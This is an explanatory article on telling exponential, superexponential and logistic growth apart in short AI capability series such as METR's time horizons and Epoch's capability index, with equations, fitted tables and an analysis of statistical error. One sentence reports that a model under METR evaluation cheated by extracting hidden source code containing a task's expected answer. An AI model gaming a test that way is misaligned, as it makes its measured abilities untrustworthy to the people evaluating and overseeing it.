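# Telling exponential, superexponential and logistic growth apart in short AI time series

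## Three growth curves and the AI data they are fitted to

A growth curve describes how a quantity changes over time. Forecasters fit one to past measurements and extend it to make predictions. Arguments about the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly involve three kinds of curve. Under exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Logistic growth starts almost the same way and then flattens towards a ceiling. Under superexponential growth, the proportional growth rate itself rises, and the hyperbolic form would reach infinity at a finite date. Most of the records that could be used to distinguish these curves cover only a few years, with a dozen or two points that matter and large errors on each.

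METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it listed its earlier estimates for twelve models released between March 2023 and November 2025. They range from 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. To show how hard it is to tell the three kinds of growth apart, the table below extends three curves fitted to those twelve points by least squares on the logarithm of the horizon. The ten-hour ceiling and the March 2028 date are illustrative assumptions, and many other choices would fit about as well.

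| Curve through the twelve points | Typical miss | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling at 10 hours | 24% | 6 hours | 9 hours |
| Exponential | 21% | 12 hours | 50 hours |
| Hyperbolic, infinite in March 2028 | 18% | 59 hours | about 70,000 hours |

The last figure is about 35 years of full-time work. Yet the three curves fit the existing points almost equally well, and their errors are far smaller than the uncertainty in the points themselves. METR's estimate for GPT-5, for example, was 138 minutes, with a confidence interval from 68 to 281. The twelve points therefore give little reason to prefer one curve's forecast to another's.

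The choice of curve matters because people who expect gradual change count on growth being slow or limited enough for institutions to adapt. Those who expect fast change think AI will speed up the research that produces better AI, which would bend the curve upwards. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) treats two widely read essays, *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*, as the opposite poles. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article adds that many premises of such arguments remain hotly contested.

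### The equations

Here y is the quantity, t is time and r is a positive constant. The curves differ in their proportional growth rate, which is the speed of growth divided by the current level.

For exponential growth,

dy/dt = ry, so y = y₀e^(rt).

An exponential grows at the same proportional rate, r, at every level, so its doubling time is constant at ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. In the table above, the exponential has r of about 1.4 per year and therefore doubles roughly every six months. A doubling time of D months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/D) per year, so small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in size. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* compares METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, with a more recent one of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth.

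For logistic growth,

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K), so y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where K is the ceiling and m is the date of the inflection point, at which the curve stops steepening. The term in brackets acts as a brake. At a tenth of the ceiling it has taken off only 10% of the growth rate. At half the ceiling, which is the inflection point, it has taken off half. Doubling from a tenth of the ceiling to a fifth takes 17% longer than a doubling at the very start, and going from a quarter to a half takes 58% longer. Once past half its ceiling, the quantity never doubles again.

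For hyperbolic growth,

dy/dt = ry^(1+a) with a > 0, so y = [ar(T − t)]^(−1/a).

The hyperbolic curve has a proportional growth rate of ry^a, which rises with the level y already reached. This is the natural way to model a feedback in which better AI makes AI improve faster. Each doubling takes 2^(−a) times as long as the one before it, a ratio called the doubling factor, d. With a = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The hyperbolic curve in the table has a of about 0.2, so d is about 0.87. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant ratio, their sum is finite even for infinitely many doublings, and the curve reaches infinity at date T. No real quantity can do this, so a hyperbolic curve can describe only a stretch of history, and growth must depart from it before T.

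Superexponential growth need not be hyperbolic. If the logarithm of y follows a parabola that opens upwards, the doubling time keeps shrinking, but y stays finite at every date.

A logarithmic axis makes these differences visible. Equal distances on it represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 10 minutes is as tall as the step from 10 hours to 100 hours, and the slope of a curve is its proportional growth rate. An exponential becomes a straight line. A logistic curve starts out straight and then bends towards the horizontal, while a hyperbolic curve bends upwards until it is vertical at T. On an ordinary axis, all three look like a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, at least until the logistic curve nears its inflection point. METR's best-known chart has a logarithmic axis, so a straight line on it means exponential progress, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting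 harder to measure AI performance*. Points that rise above the line suggest faster than exponential growth, if the measurements are reliable.

### How METR builds its series

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method METR has used since, with changes to the tasks. The method turns thousands of passes and failures into one number per AI model.

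METR began by measuring how long tasks take people. Its first suite had 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Another is to write custom graphics-processor code to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies, which takes eight hours. Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR had no usable human times, it used expert estimates.

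AI models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and every run counts as a success or a failure. For each model separately, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t_task)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When the task length t_task equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

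"Half the time" is an average over tasks of that length, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new estimates, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system works on them, since AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

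Release dates are used only in the last step, when Kwa and colleagues fit a straight line to log h against release date for the frontier models. A frontier model is one that scored higher than every earlier model when it came out. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which was 207 days in the first study. The error bars on that figure depend on assumptions about the tasks and on the choice of models. The first version of the series eventually had 33 models, 17 of them frontier models. The January 2026 revision re-estimated 14 models, 11 of them frontier models.

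The logistic curve in this procedure relates a model's success rate, which has an upper limit of 100%, to task length. It has the same formula as logistic growth over time but is otherwise unrelated to it. A model's success curve would have the same S-shape whether horizons were growing exponentially from one release to the next or had stopped growing. In Nguyen and Fithian's statistical restatement of the method, the model of success does not include release dates, and the exponential growth is an entirely empirical pattern in the resulting points. Someone who wants to test a different growth curve can therefore keep all of METR's horizons and replace only the final straight line.

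### A ceiling on what?

A claim that time horizons follow an "S-curve" can mean that the horizon itself, in hours, approaches a ceiling, or that its logarithm does. Researchers often treat the logarithm as a measure of ability. Published fits differ in which of the two has the ceiling.

Suppose horizons will never pass 2,000 hours, about one working year. If the horizon itself grows logistically, its proportional growth rate always falls, but very slowly at first. At 200 hours, the rate is still 90% of its starting value. The inflection point comes at 1,000 hours.

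The logarithm of the horizon could instead follow the S-curve, from a floor of one second up to the same ceiling. The slope of that logarithm is the horizon's growth rate, so growth is superexponential until the logarithm is halfway between floor and ceiling, and then it slows. The halfway point is the geometric mean of floor and ceiling, about 45 minutes, which frontier models passed in early 2025. This version therefore predicts a slowdown that should already be visible in METR's data, while an S-curve in the horizon itself, with the same ceiling, predicts almost none for several more doublings.

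The names of the other curves change in the same way. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits eight candidate curves to the logarithm of METR's horizon. Its "linear" curve is therefore exponential growth in the horizon, and its "exponential" curve is double-exponential growth, which is superexponential. In its "hyperbolic" curve, the logarithm reaches infinity at a finite date, which makes the curve more extreme than the hyperbolic equation above. It helps to check what y stands for in each published result before comparing them.

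### The other series

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score based on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The version in Epoch AI's analysis starts in March 2022 and has so few record-setting models that Epoch AI did not begin testing curves until June 2024, to have at least four or five points to fit. ECI scores have no unit such as hours, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that holds, a straight line in ECI means exponential growth in the horizon. However, Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any available scale measures equal steps of capability.

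Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on this version have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind METR's wider conclusions.

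Scores on a single benchmark are the simplest series and usually the shortest. A percentage of correct answers cannot exceed 100, so the curve must eventually flatten even if the underlying ability keeps improving. Kwa and colleagues note that individual benchmarks reach that point more and more quickly. For WeirdML V2, one of the tests it examined, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

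Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has a much longer record. Epoch AI's database has estimates for hundreds of models going back decades. But compute is an input to training, and it doesn't directly measure what the resulting systems can do.

Adoption surveys measure how many people or firms use AI. The United States Census Bureau has asked businesses about their AI use every two weeks since September 2023, giving several dozen readings over about three years. Like benchmark scores, the share of users cannot exceed 100%, but it is not yet clear whether it will level off well below that.

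### Where METR's series stands

Until November 2026, the latest entry on METR's chart was Claude Mythos Preview. METR added it on 8 May with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. They are unreliable because METR has too few tasks that the best models fail. Lee describes the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, for which METR estimated 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

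On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

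The numbers come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, so they deserve some caution.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. For that month, the exponential in the opening table gives 9 hours and the hyperbolic curve gives 27. The new point, a working week of about 40 hours, is above both. An exponential with a shorter doubling time would also pass through it, so the point doesn't show that growth is hyperbolic. The tasks have also changed, which can move the points even when the AI models stay the same. In the January revision, new tasks and new testing software cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate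 for GPT-5 by 55%.

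## Why the curves look alike at first and part later

Early on, the three curves in the opening table are nearly identical, and their differences are smaller than the errors in the data points.

The examples below start from a doubling time of 131 days. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post that reanalyses METR's January 2026 data, gives a similar estimate of 4.3 months if growth is exponential. Its 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is 3.7 to 5.1 months.

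### The first stretch of a logistic curve

The factor 1 − y/K in the logistic equation slows growth only slightly at first. If the doubling time would be 131 days without this factor, it is 132 days when y is 1% of the ceiling K. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 0.9r, so the doubling time is 131/0.9, or 146 days.

The level falls behind by the same percentage as the rate. Let E be the exponential that the logistic curve follows at the very start, E = Ke^(r(t − m)). Putting E into the logistic formula gives

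y = E / (1 + E/K), and therefore y/E = 1 − y/K.

A logistic curve at 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential it initially followed. That gap would be too small to see on METR's chart, where the confidence interval for GPT-5 extended by a factor of two in each direction.

The gap also opens late. With an early doubling time of 131 days, a logistic quantity takes 453 days to climb from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, and its growth over that period is nearly exponential. It reaches the inflection point only 415 days later. By then it is at half the level of the original exponential and has half its percentage growth rate.

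*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that other S-curves behave in much the same way. It writes the speed of growth as k·H(y)·y, where k is the early growth rate and H is a damping function that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For a logistic curve with ceiling K, H is 1 − y/K. While H is close to 1, the readings contain plenty of information about k but hardly any about H, which determines the ceiling.

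### Why early points leave the ceiling open

In practice, a forecaster doesn't know the original exponential and fits a new one to the points, which hides much of the gap. Suppose eleven points evenly spaced over 2.7 years, roughly the size of METR's revised series, lie exactly on a logistic curve with an early doubling time of 131 days. The table shows the exponential that passes closest to those points on a logarithmic scale.

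| Latest point, as a share of the ceiling | Doubling time of the closest exponential | Typical gap between the two curves | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 131 days | 0.2% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 133 days | 2% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 148 days | 10% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 183 days | 20% | 4 |

The likelihood of a curve is the probability of the observed points if that curve is the true one. The last column gives the likelihood of the logistic curve divided by that of the exponential, assuming that each point has an independent error of 0.4 in the natural logarithm (a factor of about 1.5), close to what METR's interval for GPT-5 implies. The usual 5% test for one extra parameter requires a ratio of nearly 7. These eleven points would give a smaller ratio even with the latest point at 80% of the ceiling, well past the inflection point.

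If the latest point is a time horizon of 12 hours, the ceiling is 120 hours in the 10% row and 1,200 hours in the 1% row. As the ceiling K grows without limit, the logistic curve approaches the exponential, so every ceiling from 120 hours to infinity has nearly the same likelihood. Random errors in the points would typically move the ratio in the 10% row by about 15% either way, which is too little to give a useful reason to prefer one ceiling to another. The points do set a lower limit on the ceiling, because a curve cannot flatten far below a level the quantity has already reached.

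The error range for the ceiling, K, is lopsided because a distant ceiling affects the latest point in proportion to 1/K, so the points measure 1/K rather than K itself. If the error range for 1/K includes zero, the range for K has no upper end. Reporting the ceiling as a best estimate plus or minus a symmetrical error probably hides this lopsidedness.

In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, Browning and Simpson (2022) call a parameter structurally identifiable if unlimited noise-free data would determine it, and practically identifiable if a finite set of noisy readings does. The logistic ceiling is structurally identifiable because three exact readings, however early, are enough to calculate r, K and m. With realistic noise, however, early readings leave the ceiling practically non-identifiable.

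*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) has an example with readings about 3, 7 and 11 years into logistic growth. Fitting only the early and middle readings left an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling, but it gave tighter estimates of the growth rate and starting level than an equal amount of data spread over all three dates. Sandberg and colleagues describe the reverse after the inflection point, when new readings determine the ceiling but add little about the early growth rate.

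The same is true of daily epidemic data. *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths* (2020) fitted logistic curves to the first two weeks of COVID-19 cases in Lombardy and found large uncertainty, especially at the upper confidence bound. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, concluded from a Bayesian fit to the Spanish epidemic that the peak could not be located from a slowdown in new infections during the expansion phase. Early estimates of a ceiling also have a poor record in practice, and *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, mentions the stricter view that none made before the midpoint should be trusted.

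Knowing the growth rate from another source helps somewhat in estimating the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy readings from a logistic curve 500 times, with a ceiling of 1 and the last reading at about 27% of it. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate. These averages make the method look more reliable than it would be in practice. A single forecaster has only one set of readings, and Sandberg and colleagues warn that the uncertainty is then far larger. Their analysis also ruled out ceilings above 2 in advance and treated all lower values as equally likely, so its starting guess was already centred on the true value.

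All of this assumes that the curve is logistic, so that its relative growth rate falls linearly as y rises. Sandberg and colleagues give a counterexample in which H stays at exactly 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling and only then falls. Below that point the growth is purely exponential, and even infinitely many perfect measurements would not reveal the ceiling. They also simulate an infection that spreads through a small group and a much larger one with different immunity. Two versions of the simulation give the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverge strongly, because the early cases come almost entirely from the small group. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to such data may get a fairly narrow range for the ceiling, but the range is narrow because the forecaster assumed the curve's shape.

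The difficulty extends beyond the ceiling. Browning and Simpson used a four-parameter model to simulate 22 daily readings of a growing tumour, added noise, and fitted several rival models, the simplest of which was logistic. The fitted curves were indistinguishable by eye. At realistic levels of noise, a standard score that weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters separated only the most complicated model from the rest.

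### Small differences in the doubling factor

Growth that is faster than exponential can hide in the same way. The doubling factor d makes the comparison simple. If the first doubling takes D days, the second takes dD, the third d²D and so on. The time needed for N doublings is

D(1 + d + d² + … + d^(N−1)) = D(1 − d^N)/(1 − d),

or simply ND when d = 1. Solving for N gives the number of doublings after t days:

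N = ln(1 − (1 − d)t/D) / ln d.

The table applies these formulas to three paths that all start at 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and take 131 days to double the first time. The last row shows how long each path takes to reach 125 working years of 2,000 hours each. That level is 14.35 doublings from the start and matters in some forecasts of automated coding.

| | d = 0.9 | d = 1 | d = 1.1 |
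|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings after 393 days | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.75 |
| Horizon after 393 days | 125 hours | 96 hours | 81 hours |
| Doublings after 786 days | 8.7 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Horizon after 786 days | 4,980 hours | 768 hours | 366 hours |
| Time to 125 working years | 2.8 years | 5.1 years | 10.5 years |

After 393 days, the fast and slow paths are both within a factor of about 1.3 of the exponential, and an ordinary error in a single measurement could account for that difference. After 786 days, the fast path is 6.5 times as high as the exponential and nearly 14 times as high as the slow path. The fast and slow paths reach 125 working years almost eight years apart, even though they differ from the exponential only in that each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

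For d below 1, the term d^N shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is D/(1 − d). With d = 0.9 that is 1,310 days, or about 3.6 years. The path reaches 125 working years after 1,021 days and goes through infinitely many more doublings in the remaining 289. Moving d closer to 1 only postpones this. With d = 0.99, which no short series could distinguish from exponential growth, the curve still reaches infinity after 36 years. When d is above 1, growth keeps slowing in proportion to the path's size but has no ceiling. The path with d = 1.1 eventually passes every level, so it is not a logistic curve.

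The forum reanalysis of METR's data found the same spread of forecasts when it fitted curves to real results. It tried four trends in the AI models' ability, which in its statistical model rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon. All four fitted the existing data about equally well. The straight-line trend (exponential growth in the horizon) gave an average date of July 2032 for a horizon of 125 years, and an upward-bending quadratic gave December 2029. The trend with a ceiling on ability almost never reached even a one-month horizon. The post also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimated date stayed close to the starting assumption.

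The data did carry some information about the shape. One of the four trends was a power law that could grow faster or slower than an exponential, and the fitted curve grew faster. The post takes this as evidence against slower-than-exponential growth, at least within that model. It also treats METR's human task times as exact, and warns that this makes its credible intervals too narrow.

### The precision of a slope and of a bend

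How much bend could a series of this size hide? Fit the logarithm of y with

ln y = a + bt + ct² + error,

where t is in years from the middle of the record. The slope b is the growth rate in the middle, and c is the curvature: zero for exponential growth, positive for superexponential growth and negative for growth that is slowing. At the two ends of a record T years long, the growth rate is b − cT and b + cT.

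For n evenly spaced points with independent errors of typical size s, the standard errors are about

s√(12/n)/T for the slope, and s√(180/n)/T² for the curvature.

The standard errors of the slope and curvature both follow from comparing the size of the trend with the noise. Over a record of length T, a straight line with slope b has a root-mean-square departure from its own average of bT/√12. A parabola with curvature c has a root-mean-square departure from the closest straight line of cT²/√180. Averaging over n points reduces the noise from s to about s/√n. Setting each departure equal to this reduced noise and solving for b or c gives the standard error.

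Gould's *Analytic Study of Grid Star and Reference Star Selection* derives equivalent formulas for detecting a star's slight acceleration from a few dozen measurements of its position. Gould writes the quadratic term as ½αt², so the variance of α has a factor of 720 where the variance of c has 180.

The √180 is so much larger than the √12 partly because a straight line can fit most of a parabola, and anyone measuring the curvature has to estimate the slope at the same time. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) reports that t and t² have a correlation of 0.97 over its temperature record, and that including the linear term makes the standard error of the curvature about four times as large.

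With s = 0.4, n = 11 and T = 2.7 as before, the standard error of the slope is 0.15 per year. A doubling time of 131 days means a slope of 1.93 per year, so the 95% range for the doubling time is about 113 to 155 days. This seems fairly precise, but the calculation assumes that growth is exponential.

The standard error of the curvature is 0.22 per year². Even if the best fit is exactly exponential, with c = 0, under a normal approximation c could still be as much as 0.44 on either side of zero, so the growth rate at the end of the record could be as much as 1.17 per year above or below the average. The doubling time at the end could then be anywhere from about 82 to 334 days. These formulas are approximations that assume many points. The exact errors for eleven points, including the uncertainty in the slope, give a range of 86 to 280 days, which is hardly more useful. A reader of such a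 chart could say that horizons had doubled about every 131 days on average, but would know very little about how fast they were doubling at the end.

The doubling factors in the last table are well inside this range. At a doubling time of 131 days, d = 0.9 corresponds to a curvature of about 0.28 and d = 1.1 to about −0.26, both little more than one standard error from zero. Over 2.7 years, the path with d = 0.9 would typically differ from the closest exponential by 15%, while single points deviate by 40% or 50%.

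### More years, more points and shared errors

In both formulas, the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, n, so doubling n within the same record divides it by 1.4. Doubling the length of the record with n unchanged halves the standard error of the slope and divides that of the curvature by four. If new points keep arriving at the old rate, n doubles too, and the standard error of the curvature falls by a factor of 5.7.

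To have an 80% chance of detecting a curvature of 0.28 at the 5% level, a forecaster needs a standard error of about 0.10. Another year of releases at the same pace would be enough, giving 15 points over 3.7 years. Reaching the same precision within the original 2.7 years would take about 53 points, nearly five times as many as before. Waiting for new releases therefore helps much more than evaluating more existing models.

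However, the extra years have to belong to the same trend. The forum reanalysis found that extending the series back to METR's older models puts a visible kink in the trajectory, which a single smooth curve struggles to fit. A parabola fitted across a kink would bend steadily even though the pace of growth had changed only once.

The newest points also have the most influence on the estimated doubling time at the end of the record. With eleven evenly spaced points, doubling only the latest horizon would shorten that estimate from 131 to 101 days. In METR's series, these points are the least certain.

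Everything so far treats the errors as independent, so that one point being too high doesn't make its neighbours more likely to be too high. But METR's points are based on the same tasks and the same measures of how long those tasks take humans. If the human time for a group of four-hour tasks is too long, every model with a horizon near four hours gets too high a score, and those models were probably released close together.

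A shared error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor is harmless here, because it changes neither the slope nor the curvature. One that drifts over time is much worse, because it looks like growth. METR's January revision lowered its estimate for a version of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which steepens the line between them. Scoring more models on the old tasks would not have revealed this.

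In a milder case, suppose neighbouring errors among the eleven points have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step along the series. The standard error of the slope is then 41% larger than with independent errors, and that of the curvature 21% larger. In practice, a forecaster who assumed independence would be off by more than this, because the fitted curve follows part of the drift, so the scatter around it gives too low an estimate of s.

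Scientists who track clocks, satellites and ground movement have studied stronger kinds of correlation. *Study of Astronomical and Geodetic Series using the Allan Variance* (Malkin, 2011) lists the variance of a fitted slope (its standard error squared) for three kinds of noise. In flicker noise, slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. In a random walk, each error is the previous error plus a new random step. For a long series with noise amplitude a, Malkin's formulas reduce to the following.

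| Noise | Variance of the slope | Effect of more points within the same T |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12a²/(nT²) | Falls in proportion to 1/n |
| Flicker | 9a²/(16T²) | None |
| Random walk | a²/T | None |

With either kind of correlated noise, the standard error doesn't depend on n, so only a longer record reduces it. Under a random walk, the record must be four times as long to halve the standard error. *Metrology and 1/f noise* (Vernotte and Lantz, 2014) shows a related limit in real measurements of a time delay, where averaging improved the result only up to about 1,000 readings.

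A forecaster could in principle estimate the correlation from the data and correct for it. In *Introduction to Geodetic Time Series Analysis*, Bos, Montillet and colleagues (2019) replace the single error s with a table of how each error varies with every other. They explain that the table is hard to fill in because, in geodetic records longer than two years, the uncertainty of a trend depends mainly on the slowest noise, and a direct estimate of the very slowest noise uses only the first and last observations. Malkin cites work suggesting that identifying the type of noise reliably takes at least several hundred points. In the study of global temperature, the researchers had enough monthly data to simulate their test for acceleration under strongly persistent errors and adjust the threshold. A dozen AI models are too few to do the same from the points alone, so forecasters have to work out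 the size and pattern of the shared errors from knowledge of how the evaluators made the measurements.

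## Choosing what to measure and on which scale

"Exponential" describes how a number changes over time, but AI ability has no inherent numerical scale. Researchers have to choose one, such as the percentage of correct answers or a length of working time, and the same AI models can follow differently shaped curves on different scales. Better measurements alone would therefore not settle the shape of AI progress.

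Some changes of scale keep exponential growth exponential. Doubling every time horizon, which could happen if the human test-takers were slower, shifts the curve upward but leaves its doubling time the same. Raising every horizon to the power 0.9 lengthens a doubling time of 131 days to 146, but the growth is still exponential. Other changes alter the curve's shape. Taking the logarithm of an exponential gives a straight line, and compressing that line to fit a percentage score between 0% and 100% gives an S-curve.

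### Scores that cannot pass 100%

METR models the chance of success on a task as σ(β(log h − log t_task)), where h is the horizon and t_task is the length of the task. If h grows exponentially, log h rises in a straight line, and the success rate on tasks of one fixed length follows a logistic curve over time. The curve has a ceiling of 100% and an inflection point when the horizon equals the length of those tasks. A forecaster can't tell from the flattening after that date whether the horizon's growth is slowing.

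The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same kind of curve. A model with capability C should score about σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Since September 2024 the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The table applies that pace to two invented benchmarks, both with α = 0.2.

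| | Capability | Easier benchmark (D = 136) | Harder benchmark (D = 164) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 136 | 50% | 0.4% |
| September 2025 | 150 | 94% | 6% |
| September 2026 | 164 | 99.6% | 50% |

In the second year, progress seems to stall on the easier benchmark and take off on the harder one, although capability rises by 14 points each year. Scores on each benchmark take about 19 months to rise from 10% to 90%, which fits Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

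A forecaster can undo the S-shape by replacing the score s with its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which rise in a straight line in both columns. This works only if the benchmark follows a logistic curve and its questions are sound. Thomas Kwa warns in a note for METR (2026) that faulty tasks could make a benchmark saturate at 98%. The log-odds would then flatten too, for reasons unrelated to AI ability.

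Even well below the ceiling, the shape of a score curve depends on which questions the designers happened to include. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, as an example. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more problems. Its mathematical ability may have improved sharply, or it may have learned one skill that solves 60 similar problems, and the score would be the same either way. The post argues that scores can roughly rank models, but that the slopes and turning points of score curves shouldn't be interpreted.

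### One picture on two axes

According to Epoch AI, ECI has no maximum score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, found that estimated capabilities rose linearly over time, even though its statistical model used no dates. Over the same years, METR's time horizons rose exponentially.

The two findings are compatible. As a rule of thumb, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year gives 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. This is almost exactly the doubling time in the previous section's examples. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* makes the same comparison with Anthropic's version of the index. The index predicted the logarithm of the 50% horizon with an R² above 0.99, where 1 means that every point lies exactly on a straight line.

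ECI has no true zero, so ratios between scores are not meaningful, and neither is the question of whether ECI itself grows exponentially. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, but it could have chosen any other two numbers. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the highest score rose from 136.6 to 162.5, a 19% increase. If Epoch AI had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of zero and kept the size of a point, the same progress would have been nearly a fivefold increase.

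Gregory Lewis argues that the two charts are essentially the same chart with a transformed axis. Part of his argument uses METR's raw scores, the share of its tasks that each model completes. Plotted against release dates, these scores look much like the logarithm of the horizon, with about six percentage points for each doubling of the horizon. This is expected from how the horizon is fitted, because when every model attempts the same tasks, the number a model completes almost determines its estimated horizon.

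Lewis then offers an explanation for the exponential that has little to do with AI. The time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. A child who has not memorised the multiplication tables needs far longer for a sum than an adult does, and the adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that a mathematics doctoral student answers quickly. Psychologists who time people on tests find a similar pattern. If difficulty is the natural scale, steady gains in AI ability will produce exponentially growing horizons because human times grow exponentially with difficulty.

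Lewis also points out that if capability is proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than all of AI's history up to Opus 4.5. METR estimates their horizons at 293 and 719 minutes, a difference of 426 minutes. Lewis concedes that the later estimate was above trend and very uncertain, and that at an 80% success rate the step is only about 40% as large as everything before it. But the same oddity arises in any exponential series, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. People accept this for computing power, where every operation counts the same, so the example is only absurd if an extra hour of horizon doesn't count the same at every length.

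ECI's equal steps come from the assumed logistic curve, on which going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different curve could fit the scores equally well and space the models differently, so ECI is not necessarily the true scale. Lewis expects the broad trend to stay the same under a different curve, though perhaps not the gaps between neighbouring models. Epoch AI also cautions that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

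### What a doubling of human time means

Defenders of time horizons reply that an hour of work is a real unit. Kwa and colleagues proposed the measure because benchmark scores had no clear real-world meaning. Kwa's note describes a horizon as the amount of serial human labour (work that one person does step by step) that an AI model can replace with a 50% success rate. Such labour has a true zero, and employers already pay for it by the hour, so "twice as long" is meaningful in a way that "twice as high on ECI" is not. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* accepts this and exempts METR's horizons from most of its criticism.

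The reply justifies the unit, but it doesn't make the horizon a measure of usefulness. Kwa points out that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI model with twice the horizon may need human help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. The unit also depends on whom METR timed. Top engineers would be faster than its test-takers. The doubling time would stay the same if they were faster by the same factor at every task length, but if their advantage grew with length, horizons measured in their time would double more slowly.

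The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. A manager who wants to know how long a job AI can take on has good reason to count hours. That reason doesn't apply to someone who wants to know whether AI research is getting better results from each year's effort, and for them a steady rise in ability may describe the record as well as an exponential rise in hours.

### Evenly spread tasks and steady scores

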